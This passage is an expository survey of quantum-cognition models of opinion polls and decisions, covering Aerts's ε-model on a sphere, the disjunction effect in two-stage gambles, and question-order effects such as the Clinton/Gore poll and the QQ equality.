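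|p + q − 1| ≤ r ≤ 1 − |p − q|

and a two-dimensional Hilbert-space model exists exactly when

(√(pq) − √((1−p)(1−q)))² ≤ r ≤ (√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)))²

*Heisenberg Uncertainty Relations as Statistical Invariants* (Fedullo, 2016) gives the second condition as 4pqr − (p + q + r − 1)² ≥ 0. The left side is zero when the three "yes" ends lie in one plane through the centre of the sphere. For the poll it is −0.07, so the poll fails the condition.

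With "yes" ends at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, p and q are equal, and only the lower limits on r matter:

| ε | p and q (60°) | r (120°) | Smallest r in a Kolmogorov model | Smallest r in a Hilbert-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

At ε = 0, the conditional probability falls linearly with the angle, as 1 − α/180°, and both models fit. At ε = 1, it is cos²(α/2), and only the Hilbert-space model fits. In the middle row, the band is between the classical and quantum cases, but the probability of 0.78 is higher than both 0.67 and 0.75, so no average of the classical and quantum predictions would produce it.

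Aerts and colleagues prove that no Hilbert-space model exists for any ε from about 0.92 up to, but not including, 1, so the quantum case (ε = 1) is isolated. Three bands at 0, 45 and 90 degrees show why. If ε is slightly below 1, the conditional probability at 90 degrees is still one half, but at 45 degrees it is a little higher than the Born rule allows. Matching these probabilities on a sphere with uniform bands would require neighbouring ends to be less than 45 degrees apart, and two such steps could not reach 90 degrees. Near ε = 0, Olivier Lévêque found numerically that a Hilbert-space model does exist over a broad range. According to Aerts, a Kolmogorov model exists only at ε = 0.

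### What the proof takes for granted

The proof counts half the population as answering "yes" to capitalism, although the selected group, those with a settled "yes", is only about 15% of the population. This error is harmless in itself, because if c is the group's share, the proof compares 0.78c with 0.44c, and the contradiction remains for any c above zero.

A more serious problem is that one event in the sample space has to represent two different things. When the pollster selects people by their view on soft drugs, the event is "has a settled yes", which covers 15% of the population, but when the pollster asks about soft drugs, it is "says yes", which covers 50%. Treating these as separate events removes the contradiction. The sample space can list each person's position on the sphere together with the point where each band would break. Then 0.78 is an ordinary conditional probability,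 the share of people with a settled "yes" to capitalism who would say "yes" to soft drugs. This is possible because the pollster asks each person only one question, so no earlier question has changed their state.

Aerts treats the two events as one because, for a classical question, they coincide except for a group of zero weight. But then the theorem shows only that some answers are open, and the example assumed from the start that 70% of them are.

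Real pollsters ask one question, record the answer and then ask the next. They cannot select people by answers they have not yet given. Czachor's *On Classical Models of Spin* distinguishes these two procedures in Aerts's original machine. The statistics are Kolmogorovian if they describe the answers that the particle's present state would give to two possible questions, but not if they describe how often a second answer follows a first answer that the particle has actually given. Experiments measure the second kind of probability.

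The poll figures change when people answer the questions in sequence. Everyone who has just said "yes" to capitalism is now at its "yes" end, so 85% of them say "yes" to soft drugs and 15% to nuclear energy. This strengthens the case against both models, since Aerts and colleagues show that such sequences have no Kolmogorov model for any ε and a two-dimensional Hilbert-space model only at ε = 1.

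Their proof uses two certainties. Suppose the "yes" ends for capitalism, soft drugs and nuclear energy were at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, with ε still at √2/2. Everyone who had just said "yes" to capitalism would say "yes" to soft drugs, and everyone who had just said "yes" to soft drugs would say "yes" to nuclear energy. In either model, everyone who had just said "yes" to capitalism would therefore also say "yes" to nuclear energy, but on the band only 62% would.

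The result holds even at ε = 0, where nothing about the band is unknown. Czachor illustrates this with a version of the machine in which electric charges replace the elastic. In terms of bands, suppose each band breaks only at −0.5, and the "yes" ends of three bands are at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. After a "yes" to the first question, the particle is at the "no" end of the third band, so asking the third question next gives "no". If the second question comes in between, the particle moves to 90 degrees, and the third question then gives "yes". A change of state is therefore enough to rule out fixed answers, unless the sample space also records which questions came before. However, a band can give a probability such as 0.75 from a known state only if it is not known where the band will break.

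In the sequence version, stating one firm opinion can unsettle another firm opinion that goes with it, which is hard to explain psychologically. For example, someone at 30 degrees has a settled "yes" to both capitalism and soft drugs. A question about capitalism draws out the expected "yes" and moves this person to 0 degrees, which is 60 degrees from the "yes" end for soft drugs. The person now has a 15% chance of answering "no" about soft drugs. This happens because the band always pulls the particle all the way to the end, even when the answer was never in doubt.

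### Larger Hilbert spaces and uneven answers

Aerts's proof excludes only two-dimensional Hilbert spaces. In two dimensions, only one state makes "yes" to capitalism certain, so all settled supporters of capitalism would have to be in that state. In a larger space, these supporters can be in different states, and the equation for the amplitudes no longer follows. If each settled group can have its own mixture of states, eight dimensions are enough to reproduce any set of Aerts's conditional probabilities, with one dimension for each combination of three answers. Such a model explains little, because it does not relate the groups to a common population.

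Adding dimensions to the Hilbert space does not help when the questions are asked in sequence. Suppose "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, and projections represent the answers and change the state in the usual way. The average product of two successive answers is then the average of (AB + BA)/2, where A and B are the operators for the two questions. In a Hilbert space of any size, these averages behave like cosines of angles between unit vectors. Agreement in about 85% of cases gives an average of 0.71 and an angle of 45 degrees, while agreement in about 15% gives −0.71 and an angle of 135 degrees. If two of the three angles between three vectors are 45 degrees, the third can be at most 90 degrees, so it cannot be 135.

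The Accardi–Fedullo test also requires symmetry. The probability of "yes" to A given "yes" to B must equal that of "yes" to B given "yes" to A, and also that of "no" to A given "no" to B. Real questions often violate this. For example, suppose three parties each have the support of a different quarter of the population, while the last quarter supports none. Nobody who supports one party supports another, so p, q and r are all zero, and the test would require 1 ≤ 0, even though every opinion is fixed. The test fails because two-thirds of the people who reject one party also reject any given other one, whereas symmetry would require none of them to. The ε-model produces this case with ε = 0, d = 0.5 and "yes" ends 120 degrees apart. For bands with an off-centre breaking point, Aerts and colleagues therefore use a weaker test that does not require symmetry between "yes" and "no", and the bands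 with fixed answers pass it.

### Adding a "don't know" box

A third box, "don't know", would remove the effect if everyone whose answer is open ticked it. Each position on the sphere would then fix one of three answers to every question, so the sphere itself could serve as the sample space of a Kolmogorov model. Among the settled supporters of capitalism, 24% would say "yes" to soft drugs and 76% would tick the box. But according to Aerts, Czachor and D'Hooghe, some people fit none of the three answers beforehand, and the box would work less well for them. The number of such people would have to be measured, since the shares used here are invented.

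Discarding the "don't know" answers and applying the test to the rest would create a violation even if the box worked perfectly. In the model, people who are settled on both capitalism and soft drugs always give the same answer to the two questions, as do people settled on both soft drugs and nuclear energy. People settled on both capitalism and nuclear energy always give opposite answers. The result would be p = q = 1 and r = 0, the worst possible failure of the test, even though everyone counted had fixed opinions on the questions they answered. The three figures come from three separate groups, since nobody is settled on all three questions.

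## When a question is left out: the disjunction effect on the sphere

A pollster who asks question A and then question B can throw away the answers to A and count only the answers to B. If A merely brought out opinions that people already held, the share of "yes" to B should be the same as in a poll without A. The law of total probability expresses this for a Kolmogorov model:

P(B) = P(A) P(B|A) + P(not A) P(B|not A)

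Here A and B stand for "yes" answers to the two questions. The right side is a weighted average, so P(B) must lie between the two conditional probabilities, whatever the weights.

On the sphere, leaving A out can change the result. Let θ_A and θ_B be the angles from the particle to the "yes" ends of A and B, and let θ be the angle between those two ends. With uniform bands, asking B alone gives

P(B alone) = (1 + cos θ_B)/2

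If A comes first, the particle starts the second question from one of A's two ends. Adding up both routes gives

P(B after A) = ¼(1 + cos θ_A)(1 + cos θ) + ¼(1 − cos θ_A)(1 − cos θ) = (1 + cos θ_A cos θ)/2

To compare the two results, picture A's band as the axis of a globe, with "yes" at the north pole. The particle and B's "yes" end are two places on this globe, and φ is the difference between their longitudes. In other words, φ is the angle at A's axis between the plane that contains the particle and the plane that contains B's "yes" end. By spherical trigonometry, cos θ_B = cos θ_A cos θ + sin θ_A sin θ cos φ, so

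P(B alone) − P(B after A) = ½ sin θ_A sin θ cos φ

This difference is the interference term. Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues derive it from arrows and projections in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*. The state arrow is the sum of a part along A's "yes" axis and a part along A's "no" axis. When B is asked alone, both parts contribute to one projection, and squaring their sum produces cross terms. When A is asked first, each part is squared separately and the cross terms disappear.

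Suppose the particle and B's "yes" end are both 60 degrees from A's "yes" end. Then 75% say "yes" to A, and 62.5% say "yes" to B after answering A. Without A, the share who say "yes" to B is 100% if the particle and B's "yes" end have the same longitude, 62.5% if their longitudes differ by 90 degrees, and 25% if their longitudes are opposite.

A's band pulls the particle to one end whether or not anyone records the answer. Averaged over many runs, the particle's new position is the point on A's band where it first landed. This average keeps the particle's height along the band but loses its longitude, and the interference term is what the longitude would have contributed to B. In the invented poll about capitalism, soft drugs and nuclear energy, φ was 90 degrees for every pair of questions, so leaving one out would not have changed the totals for another.

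### The two-stage gamble

The best-known evidence for such an effect in human decisions comes from a test of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Under this principle, someone who would take an action if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should take it without knowing whether it had happened. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported violations of the principle in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992).

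Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had just tossed a coin for a gain of $200 or a loss of $100, and to say whether they would play the same gamble again. Each student answered first as if they had won the toss, a week later as if they had lost it, and ten days after that as if they did not know the result. After a win, 69% accepted the second gamble, and after a loss, 59% did, but only 36% accepted when the result was unknown. Three separate groups of 71 people gave similar figures of 69%, 57% and 38%. Tversky and Shafir called this drop the disjunction effect because someone who doesn't know the result knows only the disjunction "won or lost".

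Later studies have found the drop hard to reproduce. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, report that Kühberger, Komunska and Perner found no significant effect in 2001, with either hypothetical or real money. Lambdin and Burdsal replied in 2007 that the only relevant participants were those who accepted the second gamble both after a win and after a loss. The original study had 40 such participants, 26 of whom declined when they did not know the first result.

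Broekaert and colleagues object that a single set of three choices is weak evidence of one person's principles, because choices are partly random. For instance, someone who accepts any such gamble with probability 0.7 will accept twice and then decline about 15% of the time, even if the missing information doesn't influence them.

FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues as "mixed". The replication reproduced Tversky and Shafir's original finding for their problem about paying to learn an outcome before deciding, but not for the gamble.

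Broekaert and colleagues also ran their own online experiments. The larger one had 1,119 participants, of whom 822 passed the attention checks. One group saw gambles with known results before gambles with unknown results, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The table gives acceptance rates in percent. The Kühberger and Lambdin rows are averages from Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Decision-making*. The last three rows follow from the choice patterns that Broekaert and colleagues list for the original stakes.

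| Experiment | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 69 | 57 | 38 |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 72 | 47 | 48 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 63 | 45 | 41 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 45 | 66 | 60 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 60 | 73 | 67 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 58 | 65 | 70 |

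The effect is reversed in the last row, where people accepted most often when they did not know the result. This reversal was clearest among the 429 more risk-averse participants, those who had turned down at least one ordinary single gamble. When known results came first, more risk-averse participants showed a small drop in acceptance when the result was unknown, as in the original effect, but correcting for tied scores raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.062. Less risk-averse participants showed neither effect reliably. The large drop of 1992 is therefore a doubtful benchmark for any model of the effect, though most have used it as one.

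### Fitting the gamble with a band

On the sphere, let A be the question "Did you win the first toss?" and B the question "Will you play again?". Suppose that learning of a win puts the particle at A's "yes" end, and learning of a loss puts it at the "no" end. These ends lie opposite each other, so the particle lands on B's band at cos θ after a win and at −cos θ after a loss. With a uniform band, the two acceptance rates are (1 + cos θ)/2 and (1 − cos θ)/2, and therefore

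P(B|A yes) + P(B|A no) = 1

With a uniform band, a person's probabilities of accepting the second gamble after a win and after a loss must add up to 1, so the gamble can be attractive after a win only if it is equally unattractive after a loss. The averages must also add up to 1, even if people differ. Tversky and Shafir's rates add up to 1.28, and the sum is above 1 in every row of the table. So although the sphere with uniform bands can produce interference, it cannot fit the results of the experiment that is supposed to show it.

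A band that breaks only in a shifted stretch removes this constraint. The following fit is an illustration and has not been published. In the part of the ε-model where both answers are possible, a particle that lands at x accepts with probability (1 + (x − d)/ε)/2. The three rates then require

- after a win, (cos θ − d)/ε = 0.38
- after a loss, (−cos θ − d)/ε = 0.18
- with the result unknown, (cos θ_B − d)/ε = −0.28

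The solution is d/ε = −0.28, cos θ/ε = 0.10 and cos θ_B/ε = −0.56. With ε = 0.5, the band breaks somewhere between −0.64 and 0.36. The particle lands at 0.05 after a win, at −0.05 after a loss and at −0.28 when the result is unknown. Because the breakable stretch has length 1, the acceptance rate equals the particle's distance from the lower end, which is 0.69 after a win, 0.59 after a loss and 0.36 when the result is unknown.

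The model matches three numbers with three fitted parameters, each of which reflects one feature of the data. The shift d reflects how attractive the gamble is on average once people know the result, cos θ reflects the ten-point gap between winners and losers, and cos θ_B reflects the drop. The data don't determine ε, since any value up to about 0.78 works. With a small enough ε, the same procedure can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1.

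An experimenter could test the fit by asking people to guess the result of the first toss before they decide. If stating a guess moved the particle as far as learning the result does, the overall acceptance rate would rise from 36% to between 59% and 69%, depending on how many people guessed "won".

### Quantum models with more dimensions

One can enlarge the Hilbert space instead of shifting the band. Aerts and colleagues represent "won" and "lost" by two perpendicular arrows of length one in three dimensions, and the unknown result by their sum, rescaled to length one. In two dimensions, "play again" is a single axis, so the two acceptance probabilities again add up to 1. In three dimensions it can be a plane, which allows any sum between 1 and 2.

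If w and l are the acceptance rates after a win and a loss, and w + l is more than 1, the model gives

u = (w + l)/2 + √((1 − w)(1 − l)) cos β

for the rate u when the result is unknown. The first term is the average of the known rates, 0.64, and the second is interference. The angle β is free, and setting it to about 142 degrees brings u down to 0.36. Given 0.69 and 0.59, the model allows any unknown rate from 0.28 to almost 1, so the fit to this one experiment is weak evidence.

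In *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, Moreira and Wichert (2016) point out that the psychological meaning of such angles is still unclear. They review several quantum models of the effect and conclude that these models work only for very small decision problems, because the number of quantum parameters grows with the problem's complexity. They add that classical models have the same difficulty.

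### Reasons, information and degrees of expectation

Tversky and Shafir explained the drop without unusual probability theory. People may have one good reason to accept after a win and another after a loss. For example, a winner can afford to lose some of the winnings, while a loser may want to win back what they lost. When people don't know the result, neither reason clearly applies, and they are reluctant to think both cases through. In support, Tversky and Shafir report that people follow the sure-thing principle once they know what they would choose in each case.

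They also gave a numerical version based on prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give more weight to losses. Suppose the value of a sum is its amount raised to the power 0.75, and losses count double. After a win, playing again is worth 60.5, compared with 53.2 for keeping the $200. After a loss, playing again is worth −37.4, compared with −63.2 for stopping. Someone who doesn't know the result sets the first toss aside and considers only the new gamble, which is worth −5.0, compared with 0 for declining. So the same person would play again after a win or a loss, but decline when the result is unknown.

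Larger stakes multiply all these values by the same factor, so the second gamble should become more attractive after a win or a loss. But in the experiments of Broekaert and colleagues, acceptance fell as the stakes rose. This version also doesn't explain why people who saw the unknown gambles first accepted more often when the result was unknown.

In *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) question whether the effect needs a new probability theory to explain it. The law applies within a single probability distribution, but revealing the result changes the situation and therefore the distribution. Among people who do not know whether they won, actual winners and losers accept the second gamble at the same rate, so the law holds trivially.

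They give an example in which half the population would play again only after learning of a win, and the other half only after learning of a loss. The acceptance rates are 50%, 50% and 0%, a larger drop than Tversky and Shafir found, yet nobody violates the sure-thing principle. From the principle alone, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a weaker condition:

w + l − 1 ≤ u ≤ w + l

In the original data, the 36% rate is above the lower limit of 28%. The totals are therefore consistent with the principle, although the individual answers of 30 of the 98 students conflicted with it. The interference formula above also always satisfies this condition, because √((1 − w)(1 − l)) is never more than the average of 1 − w and 1 − l. Any rates the formula produces could therefore come from a population in which everyone obeys the sure-thing principle.

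The same objection applies in part to the sphere, where P(B alone) and P(B after A) come from two procedures, each of which obeys the law of total probability. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens exempt from it experiments in which participants guess the outcome, such as those of Croson and Tesař. These experiments are closer to the sphere because participants are asked question A.

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* accepts the usual reading of the rates but drops the assumption that everyone privately feels certain of one outcome. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment, players defected in 97% of games when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know.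 The two known rates add up to 1.81, which is even further from the uniform band's limit than the sum for the gamble.

The model sorts participants by how strongly they expect one outcome. For the gamble, it might place 10% of participants in a group who feel sure they won, 10% in a group who feel sure they lost, and 80% in a middle group. If 29% of the middle group accept, the overall rate is 36%. The paper proves that such a model with three groups can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, including all such rates from its quantum-like counterpart. Existing experiments don't measure the middle group's rate, so it can be adjusted as freely as the angle β.

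### Markov models against quantum models

All these models can fit a set of only three rates, so Broekaert and colleagues used 30, one for each combination of three conditions, five stakes and two orders. They compared a logistic regression, a Markov model and a quantum model of matching form. The Markov and quantum models both track how a participant's state shifts over time among four combinations of belief (won or lost) and action (play or stop). The Markov model moves probabilities among these combinations, while the quantum model moves amplitudes and squares them at the moment of choice. Broekaert and colleagues found that only the quantum model could describe all major aspects of the data.

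The Markov model fails because it represents an unknown result as a weighted average of the probabilities for a win and a loss. The same process then acts on all three states and preserves this average, so the predicted rate for an unknown result always falls between the rates for a known win and a known loss. The quantum model also combines the two known states, but it adds amplitudes, which can reinforce or cancel each other. The comparison therefore counts against the averaging assumption more than against classical models in general. Broekaert and colleagues allow that a Markov model with noise between belief and choice might account for such violations.

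Other Markov models avoid the assumption. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) gives one with three states, two for the answers to A and a starting state for people who have not answered it. The starting state can have its own probability of "yes" to B, so the model can fit any disjunction effect. *An evidential Markov decision making model* (2017) also adds a state of uncertainty, and predicts the effect with fewer free parameters than the quantum model it was compared with.

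## Order effects in real polls: fitting two questions with two bands

The models of the two-stage gamble had to match only three acceptance rates. A poll that asks two questions in both orders gives eight frequencies, and the best-studied example is the Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore. Gallup interviewed 1,002 Americans on 6 and 7 September 1997. Half answered the question about Clinton's honesty before the one about Gore's, and the other half answered them in the opposite order.

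Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report that 50% said "yes" to Clinton when his name came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the rate fell from 68% when his name came first to 60% when it came second. The gap between the two shrank from 18 points to 3. The survey researcher David Moore, who reviewed the poll in 2002, called this a consistency effect.

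Those rates include people who answered neither "yes" nor "no". Leaving these people out gives the following frequencies, in percent:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both | 48.99 | 56.25 |
| "Yes" to Clinton, "no" to Gore | 4.47 | 2.55 |
| "No" to Clinton, "yes" to Gore | 17.67 | 19.91 |
| "No" to both | 28.87 | 21.29 |

Clinton's figure now rises from 53.5% when his question comes first to 58.8% when it comes second, while Gore's falls from 76.2% to 66.7%. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* says that chance cannot explain such differences with about 500 people in each order. The evidence for this is stronger for Gore, whose drop is more than three standard errors, than for Clinton, whose rise is less than two.

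If every respondent had one fixed pair of answers, the two columns would agree apart from sampling error. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* points out that the people whose answers are both "yes" are the same whichever question comes first. The order can therefore matter only if asking the first question changes something.

Wang and Busemeyer illustrate such a change with invented figures. On the sphere, their example puts the "yes" ends for Clinton and Gore 90 degrees apart. The particle starts at a point where 70% would say "yes" to Clinton and 96% to Gore when asked first. Either answer to the first question leaves the particle 90 degrees from both ends of the next band, so each "yes" rate becomes 50% when its question comes second, and the gap between them disappears. In the real poll, the rates only moved closer together.

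### Solving for the two bands

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi fit the poll with one sphere and two bands, A for Clinton and B for Gore. With no restrictions on how the bands break, their formulas could match any eight frequencies, so they add three assumptions. Under weak compatibility, a band breaks in the same way whether its question comes first or second. Answering about Gore may move the particle, but it doesn't change how people judge Clinton. Under local uniformity, each band breaks only within one stretch and is equally likely to break anywhere in it, as in the ε-model. Under sensitivity to the state before the measurement, the particle always lands on a breakable part of the band, so moving it slightly always changes the probabilities.

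The answers to the second question determine most of the model. Let θ be the angle between the two "yes" ends. After a "yes" to Clinton, the particle lands on Gore's band at cos θ, and after a "no" it lands at −cos θ. Of the people who said "yes" to Clinton, 91.64% went on to say "yes" to Gore, while 37.97% of those who said "no" to Clinton did so. By the formula of the ε-model, (x − d)/ε is twice the probability of "yes" minus 1, so

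(cos θ − d_B)/ε_B = 2 × 0.9164 − 1 = 0.833

(−cos θ − d_B)/ε_B = 2 × 0.3797 − 1 = −0.241

Adding these equations gives d_B/ε_B = −0.296, which Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi shorten to −0.29. Subtracting them gives cos θ/ε_B = 0.537.

When Gore came first, 73.86% of those who said "yes" to Gore also said "yes" to Clinton, as did 10.70% of those who said "no" to Gore. The same steps give d_A/ε_A = 0.154 and cos θ/ε_A = 0.632. The answers to the first question in each order then determine where the particle starts. Let θ_A and θ_B be its starting angles to the two "yes" ends. Then cos θ_A/ε_A = 0.224 and cos θ_B/ε_B = 0.227.

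These are all ratios, so one length still has to be chosen. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi set ε_A = 0.5, which gives ε_B ≈ 0.59, d_A ≈ 0.08, d_B ≈ −0.17, and an angle θ between 71 and 72 degrees. Clinton's band breaks between −0.42 and 0.58, and Gore's between −0.76 and 0.41. The particle starts at almost the same height on both, 0.11 on Clinton's band and 0.13 on Gore's. Gore gets more "yes" answers than Clinton when each is asked about first, because Gore's band tends to break nearer its "no" end, below the particle.

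The angle θ depends on the choice of ε_A. Any value up to about 0.66 reproduces the poll equally well, and beyond that Gore's breakable stretch would be too long for the sphere. Over this range, θ goes from about 65 degrees to nearly 90, so 71 degrees does not measure how closely people associate Clinton with Gore.

Moore's review also included a poll that asked whether Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, two baseball players ineligible for the Hall of Fame because of gambling scandals, should be eligible. Support for Rose was 66.2% when respondents were asked about him first and 53.9% when they were asked about him second. Support for Jackson was 48.3% when he came first and 35.6% when he came second. With A for Rose, B for Jackson and ε_A again set to 0.5, the fit gives d_A ≈ −0.05, ε_B ≈ 0.68, d_B ≈ 0.30 and θ ≈ 72 degrees.

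The bands must be off-centre in both polls, and uniform bands cannot be off-centre. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi conclude that the data are "irreducibly non-Hilbertian". Their conclusion section limits this claim to models in which each answer has a single axis, and most of the dispute is about that limit.

### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer showed that in Hilbert-space models of any size, the probability that the two answers differ is the same whichever question comes first. The sphere with uniform bands shows why. After a "yes" to A, the particle is at an angle θ from the "yes" end of B, so a "no" follows with probability (1 − cos θ)/2. After a "no" to A, it is at the same angle from the "no" end of B, so a "yes" follows with the same probability. The two answers therefore differ with probability (1 − cos θ)/2, whatever the starting point. Asking B first gives the same result because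 the angle between the two "yes" ends is the same.

For the general proof, let A and B be the projections onto the "yes" answers, and 1 the operation that leaves every arrow as it is. The projection onto "no" is then 1 − A or 1 − B. The probability of two successive answers is the squared length of the state arrow ψ after both projections. Projecting twice onto the same answer has no further effect, so AA = A, and

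P("yes" to A, then "no" to B) = ⟨ψ, (A − ABA)ψ⟩

P("no" to A, then "yes" to B) = ⟨ψ, (B − AB − BA + ABA)ψ⟩

In the sum, the two ABA terms cancel and leave ⟨ψ, (A + B − AB − BA)ψ⟩. Swapping A and B does not change this expression, so the total probability of unlike answers must be the same in both orders. This is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* also states it for like answers, whose total must be the same in both orders. The equality has no adjustable quantities. It allows order effects because any of the four individual frequencies may change with the order.

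Let q be the share of unlike answers when A comes first minus the share when B comes first. For Clinton and Gore, the shares are 22.14% and 22.46%, so q = −0.0032. For Rose and Jackson, they are 34.19% and 19.05%, so q = 0.1514. With about 500 people per order, sampling error alone gives q a standard error of nearly 0.03. The Rose/Jackson poll clearly violates the equality q = 0. The Clinton/Gore poll is compatible with it, but also with a true difference of up to five points in either direction.

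A single poll is thus a weak test. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) report strong support for the equality from 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two laboratory experiments. The surveys are less varied than their number suggests, because in 26 of them people rated the president's performance and said whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, and in another 15 they rated the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. Still, the surveys span a decade, and a regularity that holds in so many of them needs an explanation.

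### Four shares that should be equal

On a single sphere with uniform bands, the QQ equality is only part of what must hold. The probability (1 − cos θ)/2 applies after each possible first answer separately. In the Clinton/Gore poll, unlike answers made up about 22% of the total, so about 22% should have switched after each first answer. The actual shares were:

- 8.4% said "no" to Gore after a "yes" to Clinton.
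- 38.0% said "yes" to Gore after a "no" to Clinton.
- 26.1% said "no" to Clinton after a "yes" to Gore.
- 10.7% said "yes" to Clinton after a "no" to Gore.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi express the mismatch through three quantities that should be zero. The quantity q₁ compares the two shares from the Gore-first half, q₂ compares the two from the Clinton-first half, and q₃ compares the 38.0% with the 10.7%. They are differences between products of the observed frequencies, such as

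q₁ = P(B yes, A no) P(B no, A no) − P(B no, A yes) P(B yes, A yes)

From the table, q₁ ≈ 0.028, q₂ ≈ −0.074 and q₃ ≈ 0.030, though the paper prints −0.073 and 0.029 for the last two. The maximum absolute value is 0.25 for q₁ and q₂ and 1 for q₃, so the three values reach 11%, 29% and 3% of their maximums, respectively.

Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, obtained the same conditions from the quantum law of reciprocity. This law applies when each answer is a single axis, and makes the probability of passing from one answer to another the same in both directions. For two yes-no questions it yields what they call the Grand Reciprocity equations:

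P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no)

Subtracting each term from 1 gives the four shares of switchers, so these equations hold exactly when q₁, q₂ and q₃ are all zero. They imply the QQ equality, but data can satisfy the QQ equality without satisfying them.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on the 72 data sets that Wang and colleagues had used. For each data set, they made all six comparisons between the four conditional frequencies, with a strict correction for multiple testing. One significant difference is enough to reject the model, and they rejected it for 65 data sets. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so a model with fixed answers could account for them. In the Clinton/Gore poll, five of the six differences were significant. The exception, between 8.4% and 10.7%, could be due to chance.

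*Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) applies the Grand Reciprocity equations to another well-known case, in which people judge that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Quantum models explain this fallacy by treating "feminist" and "bank teller" as two questions that people consider one after the other. If each answer is a single axis, the equations must also hold when an experimenter asks both questions in both orders.

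*Towards a new quantum cognition model* (2016) replies that because the tests use the answers people gave, they count against models of such decisions but do not rule out quantum models of cognition in general. It suggests that models with one axis per answer might still work in special conditions, such as fast judgments. This reply does not defend the one-axis model for polls, because poll data are the answers people gave.

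### What extra dimensions add

Most defenders of Hilbert-space models had not relied on one axis per answer. Wang and Busemeyer allow an answer to be a plane or a larger subspace, and Pothos and colleagues call the single axis a simplification. With a larger subspace, two people who give the same answer can end up in different states, so reciprocity no longer follows. Physicists call such a model degenerate. The QQ equality still applies to it, because the proof assumes nothing about the size of the subspaces.

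A result that goes back to Camille Jordan in the nineteenth century shows that any two projections split a finite-dimensional Hilbert space into blocks of one or two dimensions. Neither question moves the state between blocks. In a one-dimensional block, both answers are settled. In a two-dimensional block, the questions act like two uniform bands on a sphere. For two questions, therefore, a large Hilbert space makes the same predictions as a population in which some people have settled answers and others are on spheres with uniform bands, each sphere with its own angle between the bands.

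The following split of the Clinton/Gore respondents is an illustration and has not been published. Suppose 65% have settled views on both politicians: 36.4% think both are honest, 13.2% only Gore, 0.4% only Clinton and 15.0% neither. The remaining 35% are on one sphere, with uniform bands whose "yes" ends are 60 degrees apart. Their particle starts at −0.05 on Clinton's band and at 0.52 on Gore's. When Clinton comes first, the share who say "yes" to both is

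36.4% + 35% × 0.475 × 0.75 = 48.9%

When Gore comes first, the share is

36.4% + 35% × 0.76 × 0.75 = 56.4%

The poll found 49.0% and 56.3%, and the other six frequencies match just as closely. So a Hilbert-space model can reproduce the poll, and its extra dimensions plausibly mean that many Americans had already made up their minds about both men.

This also affects how to read the reciprocity tests, because pooled answers can violate reciprocity even when every respondent obeys it, as in the illustration. A poll's conditional frequencies include only people who gave a certain first answer, so people who are likelier to give that answer count for more. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that their equations still hold after averaging, even if each respondent has a different angle between the questions. That is true of a simple average of everyone's conditional probabilities, which a poll doesn't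 measure. The tests therefore rule out one sphere with uniform bands shared by everyone, but leave open the possibility that respondents differ.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues warn against adding dimensions merely because the simple model failed. In physics, they note, a symmetry usually explains why several states give the same result, and an experimenter can often separate these states, for example with a magnetic field. They ask psychologists to do something similar by finding finer questions whose answers are single axes, so that the reciprocity equations would apply. For the split above, a pollster could ask people beforehand how firm their views are. The order effect should then come almost entirely from undecided people.

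### Why is q so often near zero?

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi interpret the small q of the Clinton/Gore poll as a cancellation. Inserting their solution into the definition of q gives

q = (cos θ/2)(1/ε_A − 1/ε_B) − (d_A cos θ_B − d_B cos θ_A)/(2 ε_A ε_B)

The first term depends on how much the breakable stretches differ in length, and the second on how far off-centre they are. With uniform bands, both terms are zero. For Clinton and Gore, they are 0.0474 and 0.0506, and the difference is −0.0032. For Rose and Jackson, they are 0.0823 and −0.0691. These are again similar in size but have opposite signs, so the difference is 0.1514. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi therefore consider the two polls structurally alike, and say that Clinton/Gore nearly satisfies the equality "by a fortuitous circumstance".

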